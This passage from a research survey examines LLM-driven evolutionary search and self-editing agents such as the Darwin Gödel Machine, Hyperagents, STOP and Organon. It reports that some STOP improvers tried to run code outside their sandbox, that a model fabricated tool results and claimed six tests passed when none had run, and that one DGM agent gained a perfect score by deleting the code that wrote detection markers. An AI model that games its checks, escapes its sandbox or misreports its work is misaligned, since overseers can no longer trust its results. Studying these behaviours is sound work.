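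Oved and colleagues call the usual advantage of evolution largely an accounting artifact, but judging by their figures, counting tokens seems to have mattered less than removing the exploits. With the exploits gone, evolution's average lead was 9% at equal numbers of proposals and 7% at equal tokens. Sampling had nearly stopped improving, so six times as many attempts helped it little. Evolution was still improving when the comparison ended and might have led by more with a bigger budget.

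The result also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, after the same checks, evolution beat sampling by 53% to 59% on Cloudcast and by 15% to 25% on transaction scheduling.

On tasks where independent sampling scores within 5% of evolutionary search, the changes to the population during a run add little. Nearly all of the final score must come from the model, the prompt and the evaluator, and the run improves none of these. This is a separate reason to doubt that such a search improves itself.

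### Where building on earlier results helps

The Heilbronn results show that repeatedly improving a good program helps on some problems. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) describes another such case, a search for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among different services. Each method could propose 64 programs per run. Evolution kept finding better programs throughout the run, while prompting alone gained little after the first few attempts. The limit was on proposals, not tokens, so prompting may have used fewer tokens, but extra attempts would probably not have helped it much.

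This kind of improvement may not need a population. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) kept only the best program found so far and repeatedly asked a model to edit it. This is hill climbing with a language model in place of random mutation. It beat repeated edits of the original program on two of three mathematical problems and did about as well on the third. On circle packing, it slightly exceeded AlphaEvolve's published result in under five hours on eight graphics processors. Adding an archive, rules to preserve variety or several programs in one prompt did not help. A simple hill climber also competed well with population-based search in the Royal Road experiments.

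*Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested similar ideas on 40 programming contest problems, using 600,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.6, or about four dollars' worth, on each. Its refinement method writes a program, revises it using test results, and starts over after six turns.

| Method | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 54 | 1,560 |
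| Independent sampling | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve, adapted to the test | 27 | 1,402 |

ShinkaEvolve tested few programs because examples from its archive filled almost half of each prompt. It also gained less from each program it tested. Sampling tested many more programs but never revised any of them. On ten contests held after the model's knowledge cutoff, refinement had no advantage over independent sampling. It scored slightly lower, although the difference was within the noise.

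Refinement works better when the feedback includes more than a score. When the model was given the result of each test and any error messages, it fully repaired a partly failing program on the next turn 52% of the time, compared with 36% when it was given only the total score and the number of tests passed. Standard evolutionary search uses only the score, so it would miss much of this information even if its model could use it.

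Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, compared 30 ways of organizing a search on 12 combinations of model and problem, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. No method was reliably best, and versions of OpenEvolve generally did worse than simpler alternatives. Early progress predicted the final result, so the researchers suggest starting several kinds of search, stopping the weak ones and giving the rest of the budget to the others.

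### How to build a fair test

In a fair test, every method uses the same model, prompt, search space and evaluator. Every call to the model counts toward the same limit, including calls that plan the search without producing a program. Researchers should try to break the evaluator before the search begins, as Cheng and colleagues recommend, and check the winning programs from every method afterwards. Final scores should come from test cases that were not used in the search.

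The test also needs many runs, because luck can decide a comparison of the best results. Gupta and colleagues ran their simplest method 30 or 100 times on each combination of model and problem. They then calculated how often the best of five of those runs would equal the best of five from a more elaborate method. If this happens often, the elaborate method's result may just be due to luck.

Researchers can also commit in advance to how they will report results. In an early batch of experiments, Xu and colleagues found that their method, FlashEvolve, led ShinkaEvolve by 241 points. Before running a later batch, they agreed that a new lead below 180 points would replace the 241 in the paper's abstract and introduction, and the new lead was 162.

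## The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, where the candidates are agents that edit themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, named after an older design that nobody has run at scale, evolves *coding agents*, which are programs that let a language model read, write and run code. Each agent makes its successors by editing a copy of its own code, so a run can change part of the system that writes new candidates. In the searches described so far, the candidates did not write other candidates. In AlphaEvolve, for example, the candidate programs searched for ways to multiply matrices, and Gemini wrote the next programs.

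### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It starts with two pieces of software, one that works on the task and one that searches for proofs. The proof searcher has axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the initial software and a utility function *u*. Typically *u* is the total reward *r* that the machine can expect from the present time *t* until the end of its life at time *T*:

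$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

The searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now gives a higher *u* than leaving the software as it is. When it finds both, the machine runs the new program, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

One of Schmidhuber's examples is nearly the same as the van's problem. The machine has a limited time to find a short loop through all the points of a network, and its only reward is 1 divided by the length of the best loop it has found when the time is up. Before adopting a new method, it has to prove that the method will give a higher expected reward, after allowing for the time the switch takes.

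The Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than keeping its current software, which would go on searching for other rewrites. The proof therefore also shows that the machine has nothing to gain by waiting, and Schmidhuber concludes that no accepted rewrite can trap it at a local optimum. Because the proof also takes every later rewrite into account, the design needs no separate level for improving how the machine improves itself. The machine can even replace its utility function if the new one is better by the old one's standard.

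This guarantee covers only what the machine can prove. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore some good rewrites. In practice, the time it takes to find proofs is a larger problem. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tests programs that write proofs, and it gives longer programs a much smaller share of the time. With ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one step in 10²⁰, or one every 3,000 years at a billion steps a second. The machine could speed up its searcher, but only after proving that the change was worthwhile.

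Ten years later, in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), Schmidhuber's collaborator Steunebrink said an implementation was still "ongoing work". *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) dates the first feasible versions to after the arrival of capable language-model agents, and those versions do without the proofs.

It is hard to prove that a change to such an agent will improve it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gains a new testing tool. Depending on how the language model was trained and what else the agent uses, the tool may confuse the agent, even though it seems bound to help. No axioms describe a language model well enough to prove whether the tool will help, so the practical way to find out is to try it.

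Schmidhuber had also used testing in earlier systems. His "success-story algorithm" let a learner modify itself and later undid any modifications that had not led to faster reward. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise between proof and simple testing. Its system accepts a change only if a separate round of tests supports it strongly enough, and it limits the risk of accepting a bad change over the whole run. A stricter limit lets in fewer harmful changes, but the system misses more useful ones or has to run more tests.

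### STOP, an improver that improves itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built an early version with language models. Their starting improver is a short program that asks a language model for several better versions of a given solution and returns the one with the highest score. The solution can be any program, so it can be the improver itself:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat u,\ I_{t-1},\ L)$$

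Here *L* is the language model, and $\hat u$ measures the average quality of the solutions an improver produces on a set of tasks. $I_{t-1}$ appears twice because it is both the program that does the improving and the program to be improved.

The main task was to work out a hidden rule about bit strings from examples, some of which were mislabelled. With GPT-4, the improvers did better on new examples after one to three rounds of self-improvement. With the weaker GPT-3.5, they got worse on average, and only 12% of runs improved by at least 3%.

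Zelikman and colleagues then tried one of the better GPT-4 improvers on five tasks that had played no part in its development.

| Task | Starting solution | After the original improver | After the improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Modified quadratic assignment | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Max-cut | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
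| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

This is close to the swap test, because both improvers started from the same solutions. Some of the gain may come from extra calls to the model, since at least one improved version kept calling the model until its allowance ran out, while the original requested only one batch of ideas.

GPT-4 often proposed familiar search methods for the improver, including simulated annealing and genetic algorithms. Many of its genetic algorithms mutated random characters of code, which almost never works, but some had the language model do the mutation and crossover.

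The evaluator had a loophole here too. Some programs returned their predictions in an array of the wrong shape, and the scoring code gave them an accuracy above 1,000%. In a separate test of 10,000 edits, 0.42% of GPT-4's new improvers tried to run code outside the sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain the code, and the accompanying comments gave reasons such as efficiency.

Zelikman and colleagues say that STOP is "not full recursive self-improvement" because the language model never changes. They also note that a program that is better at improving other solutions may not be better at improving itself. STOP keeps only one improver at a time, so a bad edit can spoil every later version.

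### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents instead. Its first agent is deliberately simple. It has a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files, and the editing tool can only replace a file as a whole. A run then proceeds as follows:

```
A ← the first agent, with its score
repeat until there are 80 new agents:
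    choose a parent p from A
    a second model reads a record of p failing at a task
        and proposes one change to p's code
    c ← p makes that change to a copy of itself
    score c on coding tasks
    add c to A if it can still edit code
```

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few children. If an agent solves a fraction *α* of its tasks and has *n* children that can still edit code, its weight is

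$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the total. Suppose the archive holds three agents:

| Score | Children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 35% |
| 40% | 1 | 0.134 | 48% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 17% |

The second-best agent is the most likely to be chosen as a parent, because the best has already been chosen several times. Any agent without a perfect score can still be chosen, however poorly it performs.

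The second model is OpenAI's o1, which diagnoses the failure and writes the proposal as a request to a software engineer. The parent agent then carries out the request, using the same tools it uses on other people's code. In the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet powered the agents both when they edited themselves and when they took the tests.

The tests came from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects. Each new agent first tried 10 tasks. If it could still edit code, it tried 50 more, and the strongest agents tried another 140. Another experiment used Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, which the agents solved using OpenAI's o3-mini.

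### What self-editing and the archive contributed

The best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the run, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full benchmark is the fairer measure because the run selected the best agent by its score on those 50 tasks.

The improvements were mostly ones a human engineer might make. The agents gained tools for viewing part of a file and replacing a single piece of text. They also began attempting a task several times and having a language model pick the best attempt. Part of the gain therefore came from using more computation on each task, and Zhang and colleagues confirm that the better agents generally cost more to run.

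The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which ones mattered. In one version, the first agent made all the edits, however good its descendants became. Another had no archive and always edited the latest working agent. A third kept the archive but always chose the best agent as the parent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
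| First agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

An ordinary search with an unchanging editor thus made about 60% of the full gain on both benchmarks. Letting the agents edit themselves accounts for the rest, if the comparison is fair. It was not quite fair on cost, because the full SWE-bench run took two weeks and about $22,000 of computing, while the version with the unchanging editor took about $10,000. But that version's progress had already slowed, so more time might not have helped it much. The gap on Polyglot is also unlikely to be due to chance, because three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of only 2.3 points.

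The share of new agents that can still edit code is a closer measure of editing skill. It was 51.3% in the full system and 32.5% when the first agent made every edit, so later agents seem to produce broken agents less often. However, self-editing did not help in the version without an archive, where the share was also 32.5% and the system had nothing better to return to after a bad edit.

As Chen and colleagues argue about such comparisons, none of this directly shows that a late agent edits better than an early one. That would require a swap test between the first agent and the last.

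### The agent that removed the evidence

Zhang and colleagues also used the system on a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input became very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool command and an invented result instead of using the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add markers to the log whenever a tool really ran, and told the agents not to change them. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. They scored each agent on three tasks, with 2.0 as the perfect score.

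One agent reached 1.67 without cheating, partly by adding code that removed invented results from the output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two edits in its lineage by deleting the code that wrote the markers. The detector then found nothing, but the model could still invent results. The detector's code was hidden from the agents, and Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating happened more often when agents could see that code.

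Similarly, GenProg deleted the files with the correct answers. In both systems, the scoring program stayed the same, but a candidate could alter something the program relied on. Self-editing agents are particularly prone to this when the evidence for their score comes from code they can rewrite.

### Why better coding can mean better self-editing

The Darwin Gödel Machine does not separately test how well an agent improves agents. Zhang and colleagues assume that the coding score is a good guide to this ability, because editing an agent is itself a coding task. For example, a tool for replacing one line helps an agent fix a fault in a web framework and change its own code without breaking it.

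The assumption that agents with higher scores are also better at editing themselves fails for most tasks other than coding. If the benchmark scored poems, selection would favour agents that wrote better poems, but those agents would be no better at editing Python. Even coding benchmarks test only part of what self-improvement requires, because each task describes the problem to fix, whereas improving an agent also requires deciding what to change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 makes that decision, and the agents' edits cannot improve how it does so.

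The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, judges an agent by how its descendants turn out. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the measure's name as "clade-level metaproductivity", after the biologist's term for an ancestor and its descendants. The estimate pools the descendants' test results into one success rate. For example:

| Agent | Own results | Descendants' results | Pooled rate |
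|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 20 | 2 of 10 and 10 of 50 | 12 of 60, or 20% |
| B | 7 of 20 | 24 of 40 and 6 of 20 | 30 of 60, or 50% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine would choose A nearly three times as often as B, because A has the better score and both have two children. But B has the higher pooled rate. Counting each agent's own results as well would still leave B ahead, by 46% to 28%. Pooling also limits the influence of a descendant with only a few tests.

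This comes closer to measuring what matters for recursive self-improvement, but it still doesn't distinguish whether B's descendants do well because B is good at editing or because B's code is easy to improve.

### Hyperagents

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, removed the need for coding skill and editing skill to match. Two of them, Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune, had also worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine. A *hyperagent* is a single program that combines a *task agent*, which does the task, and a *meta agent*, which edits the program. The meta agent can edit itself as well as the task agent, and it decides what to change, so the system no longer needs o1's fixed diagnosis.

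Both parts start out very simple. The task agent passes the task to a language model and returns the answer. The meta agent receives the location of the code, the earlier results, the number of rounds left, and an instruction to change anything it chooses. The archive works as before.

The researchers used four domains:

- **Coding** used the Polyglot exercises.
- **Paper review** meant predicting whether a machine-learning conference had accepted or rejected a paper.
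- **Robotics** meant writing a reward function, the rule that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour while it learns. During the run the robot had to walk forward. In the final test the agent had to write a new function that would raise the robot's body as high as possible.
- **Mathematics grading** meant marking solutions to Olympiad problems, with human experts' marks as the standard. The researchers kept this domain back for testing the improvers.

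On the full coding benchmark, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The table gives the results for paper review and robotics on tasks the agents had not seen. Each figure for a search is the median of five runs.

| Method | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, adapted by hand to each domain | 0.590 | 0.348 |
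| Hyperagents, with the meta agent fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing human-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates how much the agents improved at judging papers. The initial agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. Figures that one hyperagent recorded during a run imply that about half the papers had been accepted, so a program that gave a correctly formatted "reject" for every paper would score about 0.5.

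Hyperagents clearly beat the original Darwin Gödel Machine and the two reduced versions, but their lead over the hand-adapted system was not statistically significant in either domain. The editable improver therefore did about as well as one that people had tailored to the job. In the robotics test, its reward functions usually made the robot jump, which was a better solution than just standing tall, as the robot often did with the hand-adapted system's reward functions.

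### Moving the improvers to mathematics

In the most informative experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics would also be better at producing mathematics graders. They took one hyperagent from each of five earlier runs, choosing those whose descendants had improved most within a few edits, and gave each one 50 attempts to produce a better grader. Their measure, *improvement@50*, is the test score of the best new grader minus that of the starting grader. They kept the meta agent fixed during these attempts, so the measure shows only how well it improves other programs.

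The evolved hyperagents gained 0.630, while hyperagents that had not evolved and agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing. The researchers then transferred the two parts separately to isolate the improver's contribution.

| Part taken from the earlier runs | Median gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
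| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

Comparing "neither" with "meta agent only" amounts to a swap test. The two improvers started from the same task agent and had the same number of attempts in a domain new to both, and the evolved one did far better. This is much stronger evidence than a rising score within a single run.

The improvers had acquired habits that are useful in any domain. Some wrote code to record every agent's scores and check whether recent changes were helping. They also kept notes for their successors. One note recorded that the latest paper reviewer was accepting 94% of papers and its accuracy had fallen from 61% to 52%. A later note described stricter rules to correct this.

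The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The initial grader scored zero because of its format, so much of the 0.620 may come from fixing the format, which the unevolved improver usually failed to do in 50 attempts. The budget was also measured in attempts, not computation, and an improver that keeps notes may use more computation per attempt.

The advantage also shrank over a longer run. After 200 rounds of editing themselves on mathematics grading, hyperagents from earlier runs reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier experience gave them a head start, but there is no clear sign that it led to higher final scores.

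In a final experiment, where the format was not a problem, Zhang and colleagues paired an evolved meta agent with ProofAutoGrader, an existing grader designed by people. After 200 rounds, accuracy on the full benchmark had risen from 56.1% to 60.1%, but the average size of the grading errors had fallen only slightly, from 0.178 to 0.175.

### What stayed fixed

By the authors' own account, these parts of the system did not change during the main experiments:

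- the language models
- the set of tasks
- the way the system evaluated agents
- the rule for choosing parents

"Hyperagents" reports preliminary results from letting the system change part of the outer loop. It says that keeping the loop fixed makes experiments safer and more stable but limits how far the system can modify itself. "Darwin Gödel Machine" says it kept the search procedure fixed because evolving that too might take exponentially more computation to reach the same scores. Schmidhuber's meta-evolution had the same difficulty.

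Zhang and colleagues write that hyperagents offer a glimpse of systems that "continually improve their search for how to improve", but they add that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". The transfer experiment supports this caution, because it showed that evolved improvers write better task agents but did not test whether they write better improvers.

### Search over agents, or self-improvement

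From the outside, the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents are both evolutionary searches. A fixed program chooses parents from an archive, obtains altered copies, scores them and stores the results. The candidates are agents, which are themselves programs. Lu applies the computability theorem to the Darwin Gödel Machine and finds that a fixed program with access to the same language model and test results could carry out the whole process, including the edits to the improver.

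Much of an agent's score also depends on its language model, which the run cannot change. On Polyglot, 80 new agents raised the score with o3-mini from 14.2% to 30.7%. The first, unimproved agent scored 32.0% when given Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead, and the evolved agent scored only 33.3% with that model. The SWE-bench agent's improvements carried over better to a different model. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the first agent.

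Zhou (2026), in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, found a similar limit with another system that rewrites both its agent and the code that improves the agent. The system made large gains on moderately difficult text-based games but none on NetHack, which was beyond the language model's ability. Zhou also notes that in recent evaluations, such systems have overfit to the tasks used in the search or gained no more than simple sampling did.

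The case for self-improvement is that the five-step argument no longer applies. Its second step is that no candidate ever runs the search, but here the candidates carry out the variation. An agent that survives selection writes the next agents, and its improvements affect how well it writes them. CMA-ES can only set the numbers in a fixed formula during a run, while a hyperagent can give its improver a memory, a new procedure or any other code.

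Lu's theorem doesn't refute this case, because it ignores how long a search takes. The fixed outer loop doesn't refute it either, since a system can keep its goal and its rule for choosing parents and still get better at producing improvements. The objection about the language model is stronger, because a fixed part that does a large share of the optimizing limits how much the rest can add. The Polyglot results suggest that a system can be close to that limit.

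Both systems improve themselves in the weak sense, and hyperagents have also produced improvers that work better on a new kind of task. In Yampolskiy's classification, that puts them somewhere between self-improvement and recursive self-improvement, which also requires each version to be better at improving the next.

Researchers inside and outside the projects seem to agree that self-improving AI has not yet been achieved. Schlak (2026) interviewed Zitong Yang, who had just completed a doctorate on the subject at Stanford University, for the Der Spiegel article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* Yang said that people still decide which code an AI should improve, and that the main gap is verification, because AI systems are not yet good enough at judging their own results. Jeff Clune, a co-author of both papers, has co-founded a company that has raised more than $650 million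 to develop self-improving AI. He put the chance of achieving it at about 10% within two years and 50% within five, so he evidently does not think that either of his systems is such an AI.

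## Organon and the Red Queen Gödel Machine, where the search procedure or the evaluator changes

In the Darwin Gödel Machine and the main Hyperagents experiments, agents could edit themselves but could not change how the system chose parents or scored results. Two other systems from 2026 each allow one of these to change. Organon's agent can rewrite most of its search procedure during a run, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluators as better ones evolve. EvoX and AdaEvolve, two of the searches in the database scheduling comparison, adapt only a few chosen parts of the search.

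### EvoX and AdaEvolve

EvoX runs one search inside another. The inner search evolves programs as usual, with a language model writing the variations. A *strategy* determines which program the model edits, which others it sees as examples, and whether it should make a small refinement, a redesign or any edit it likes. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *EvoX*, treat the strategy as a candidate too. After a window of *W* steps, normally a tenth of the budget, the outer search scores the current strategy:

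$$J = \frac{(s_{\text{end}} - s_{\text{start}})\,\log(1+s_{\text{start}})}{\sqrt{W}}$$

Here $s_{\text{start}}$ and $s_{\text{end}}$ are the best program scores at the start and end of the window. The logarithm gives more weight to progress from a high score, where gains are usually harder. If the gain falls below a threshold, GPT-5 reads a record of earlier strategies and a summary of the population, then writes a new strategy. The programs found so far stay in place.

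In one 100-step run, EvoX searched for a program that removes noise from a changing signal. It began by choosing parents at random. At step 20 it switched to refining only the best program, which didn't help. At step 40 it began pairing programs with complementary strengths, such as smooth output and a short delay, and the score soon rose by 0.119. Two later strategies, one for large redesigns and one for small refinements, added 0.056 and 0.022. The final score was 34.1% higher than that of a run that chose parents at random throughout. Random choice is a weak baseline, but on the Heilbronn problem EvoX also started from four other strategies, and each time it did better than a search that kept the starting strategy.

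AdaEvolve adjusts its search by formula. As *AdaEvolve* (2026) explains, it keeps several populations and tracks each one's recent improvement, *G*, which rises after large percentage gains and fades when progress stops. Leaving out a tiny constant, the probability that the next step explores instead of refining is

$$I = 0.1 + \frac{0.6}{1+\sqrt{G}}$$

*I* ranges from 0.7 for a stalled population towards 0.1 for a fast-improving one, but the formula has little effect at ordinary rates of progress. If every new program beat the previous best by 10%, *G* would settle at 0.01 and *I* would be about 0.65. Even if the score doubled every time, *I* would fall only to 0.4. AdaEvolve's other adjustments may matter more. It gives more of the budget to populations that have recently made progress, and when all of them stall, a language model suggests new approaches.

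AdaEvolve's formulas never change, so it mostly adapts as CMA-ES does, by setting numbers within a fixed procedure. EvoX can write new selection rules, but it cannot change the window, the threshold or the way it scores strategies. *EliteTable* (Farmer, 2026) uses the name "self-improving" for a search whose selection, variation and evaluator all stay fixed, so the name does not show how much a search can change.

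### How Organon works

In October 2026 a team at Huawei put a single agent in charge of the whole search procedure. Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Organon*, describe a loop that works roughly like this:

```
H ← the starting program, with its score
repeat until the budget runs out:
    the agent decides how many candidates to try next
    the current search makes and scores them, and adds them to H
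    the agent inspects H
    the agent keeps the search as it is, or rewrites part of it
```

*H* contains the population and a record of everything tried so far. The initial search is an ordinary one that picks parents by score, has worker agents edit them, and keeps the best programs. The main agent can replace any of these steps. It can also change its memory, diagnostic tools, instructions to the workers and working loop. If a change turns out badly, the agent can undo it without losing the programs found in the meantime.

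The agent cannot change the task's evaluator, the starting program or the budget of 100 candidates per task. It can choose a different language model for its workers but cannot retrain one.

Ahmed and colleagues ran Organon once on each of 21 tasks. The agent made its first revision after one to eight candidates and adopted 2 to 22 revisions per run, with a median of 11. In every run it changed how the workers made variations, and in 16 it rearranged the loop itself, usually so that several workers could run at once.

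### From a faulty memory to better routes

One task, AHC027, is a programming contest problem that asks for a program to plan the best repeating cleaning route. The first four candidates were all worse than the starting program. The agent then gave its workers a digest of earlier attempts, made from the first line of each worker's report. Every report began with the same standard text about checks, so the digest was useless. The agent noticed this when it read the digest, and switched to the line that described what each worker had done.

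With a working memory, the agent could sort the attempts by which part of the program they had changed. Changes to how the program built a route had clearly worsened the score in six cases and improved it in only one, while changes to how it improved an existing route had nearly always helped. The agent therefore directed its workers to the part that improves routes. In the next stretch of search, a worker added a step that removes two legs of a route and reconnects the pieces the other way, which would also work for the delivery van.

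The agent then introduced a form of crossover that copies only what a program has added to its parent. The first two uses carried the new step into another branch of the population and improved the score by 1.28% and 0.48%. By the end of the run, the cost was 14.9% lower than the starting program's.

The repaired digest helped the agent decide what else to revise, so one improvement contributed to later ones. Recursive self-improvement requires this kind of feedback. But nobody repeated the run without the repair, so we can't tell how much the repair contributed.

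Some of the agent's revisions did harm. In another run, a new survival rule kept the five weakest programs and discarded the strongest. The agent noticed that strong programs were disappearing, corrected the rule and revived a discarded program, whose descendant became the final winner. In a third run, the agent got a sign wrong in a rule for assigning work and never found the mistake. In twelve runs, the agent withdrew at least one revision. These cases support Hanson's warning that the ability to change one's own methods does not guarantee the wisdom to change them well.

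### Organon's results

Ahmed and colleagues compared Organon with OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX.

| Tasks | Organon's results |
|---|---|
| 10 programming contests (ALE-Bench Lite) | Best on all 10 |
| 4 kernels for graphics processors | Best on 3 |
| 3 mathematical problems | Best on 1 |
| 4 problems in computer systems | Best on 3, and all four searches tied on the other |

On ALE-Bench Lite, Organon averaged 2,478.6 points, 20.5% more than the next best system, EvoX, which averaged 2,056.3. More than half of this lead comes from two contests, and on the other eight the lead is about 12%. The points reflect how a program would have ranked among the contestants, so a small improvement in the solution can add many points. In the contest with the largest lead, Organon raised the score on the public test cases by 2.5%, but its points rose from 1,981 to 3,451, which would have won the contest.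 On the three systems problems where Organon came first, its leads were 1.1%, 0.1% and less than 0.01%.

Ahmed and colleagues only partly matched the budgets. Every search used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and could propose at most 100 candidates per task, although Organon gave 38 candidates to another model that ranks slightly lower. They did not match the number of tokens. Organon's main agent made extra calls to inspect results and write tools, and some of its revised loops tested and repaired a program before recording it. In one contest, a program could go through two rounds of repair and still count as a single candidate.

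Ahmed and colleagues also did not run the search with revision switched off, which would have been the most useful comparison. They report that on 14 of the 21 tasks, at least 70% of the improvement came after the first revision. This is weak evidence that the revisions helped, because at least 92 of the 100 attempts usually came after the first revision, and a search without revisions would also make most of its progress during those attempts.

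On the LayerNorm kernel task, seven of Organon's first eight candidates failed because the benchmark mishandled programs with an indented import line. The agent found the cause and told its workers, and the next stretch of search produced a kernel about 16 times as fast as the standard one. Organon finished with an 18.7-fold speed-up, but OpenEvolve, whose search procedure never changes, reached 16.1-fold on the same task. Revising the search procedure may therefore have helped, but it wasn't necessary for most of the gain.

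Swapping the last version of the search procedure for the first, and comparing their results with the same number of tokens, would show whether the procedure itself had improved.

### A fixed evaluator with a changing search

Organon shows that a fixed evaluator is not enough to make a system conventional search. It is a real version of the chess-playing agent imagined earlier. Its official evaluator never changes, but during a run the system can replace its selection and variation procedures, and even the procedure for deciding what to replace.

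The agent can also improve how it uses the evaluator. On one kernel task, a single program's measured speed-up varied between 3.02 and 3.29, so the agent began ranking programs by the average of repeated measurements. On another task, where many programs had identical scores, it favored the simpler ones. The official score still determined success, but the agent could better choose which programs to develop.

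An Organon run may still not produce a generally better improver. Each task starts again from the original search procedure, and some of what the agent learns probably applies only to that task. In one contest, for example, it found that large redesigns helped only when the parent program was short. Like the covariance matrix in CMA-ES, this finding could be useful for one problem and misleading for the next. Ahmed and colleagues leave transfer between tasks to future work.

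### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces evaluators

Organon needs a task with a reliable evaluator, but no automatic test can show whether a scientific paper is good. A language model can review papers instead, but a program evolved to satisfy a fixed reviewer may get higher scores without writing better papers. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the reviewers evolve too. The name comes from the biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

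Each candidate contains agents that do the tasks, evaluators, and a meta agent that can edit all of them and itself. The system chooses parents by the pooled success of their descendants. It also divides each run into *epochs*. For paper writing, an epoch goes like this:

1. One frozen reviewer judges all the writers' papers.
2. Meanwhile, the system tests new reviewers on an *anchor*, a fixed set of papers that people had already accepted or rejected.
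3. At the end of the epoch, the reviewer with the best anchor score takes over. The old reviewer stays if there is a tie.
4. If a new reviewer takes over, the system erases every score that depended on the old one.

The anchor score is a cautious estimate of a reviewer's true accuracy. For a reviewer with *S* correct decisions and *F* wrong ones, it is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*) distribution, which describes the plausible values of that accuracy. A reviewer that got 8 of 10 papers right scores about 0.53, while one that got 70 of 100 right scores about 0.62. The second would take over, because ten papers are too few to justify confidence in the first.

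### Why the system erases old scores

Suppose a lenient reviewer accepts 32 of writer A's 40 papers, and then a stricter reviewer takes over. The stricter reviewer accepts 3 of A's next 10 papers and 18 of 40 papers by a new writer, B.

| Writer | Old reviewer | New reviewer | Mixed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 of 40 | 3 of 10, or 30% | 35 of 50, or 70% |
| B | None | 18 of 40, or 45% | 18 of 40, or 45% |

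The search would favour A based on the mixed record, even though B does better under the only reviewer that has judged both. If the new reviewer kept accepting 30% of A's papers, A would have to submit about 84 more before its mixed record fell below B's. Chen and colleagues had warned about this problem.

After replacing the reviewer, the system keeps the old papers and gives one to the new reviewer only if the search returns to its writer. The system can replace the reviewer only at points set at powers of two, so each epoch is longer than the last. In a run of 12,288 evaluations, this limits repeat judgements to 24,576. Rejudging everything after every evaluation would take about 75 million.

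Iacob and colleagues tested the effect of erasing old scores by running the system without that step. Rankings then barely changed when a new reviewer took over, and eventually the system stopped replacing reviewers. The final reviewer's accuracy on the anchor was 92.9%, compared with 95.0% for the full system, but this difference is smaller than the margin of error of about 10 points on each figure. The experiment supports the explanation of why old scores cause trouble, but it doesn't show that erasing them produces a better reviewer.

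They also tried keeping the same reviewer throughout. By the end it accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so its scores could no longer guide improvement.

### Results on code, papers and proofs

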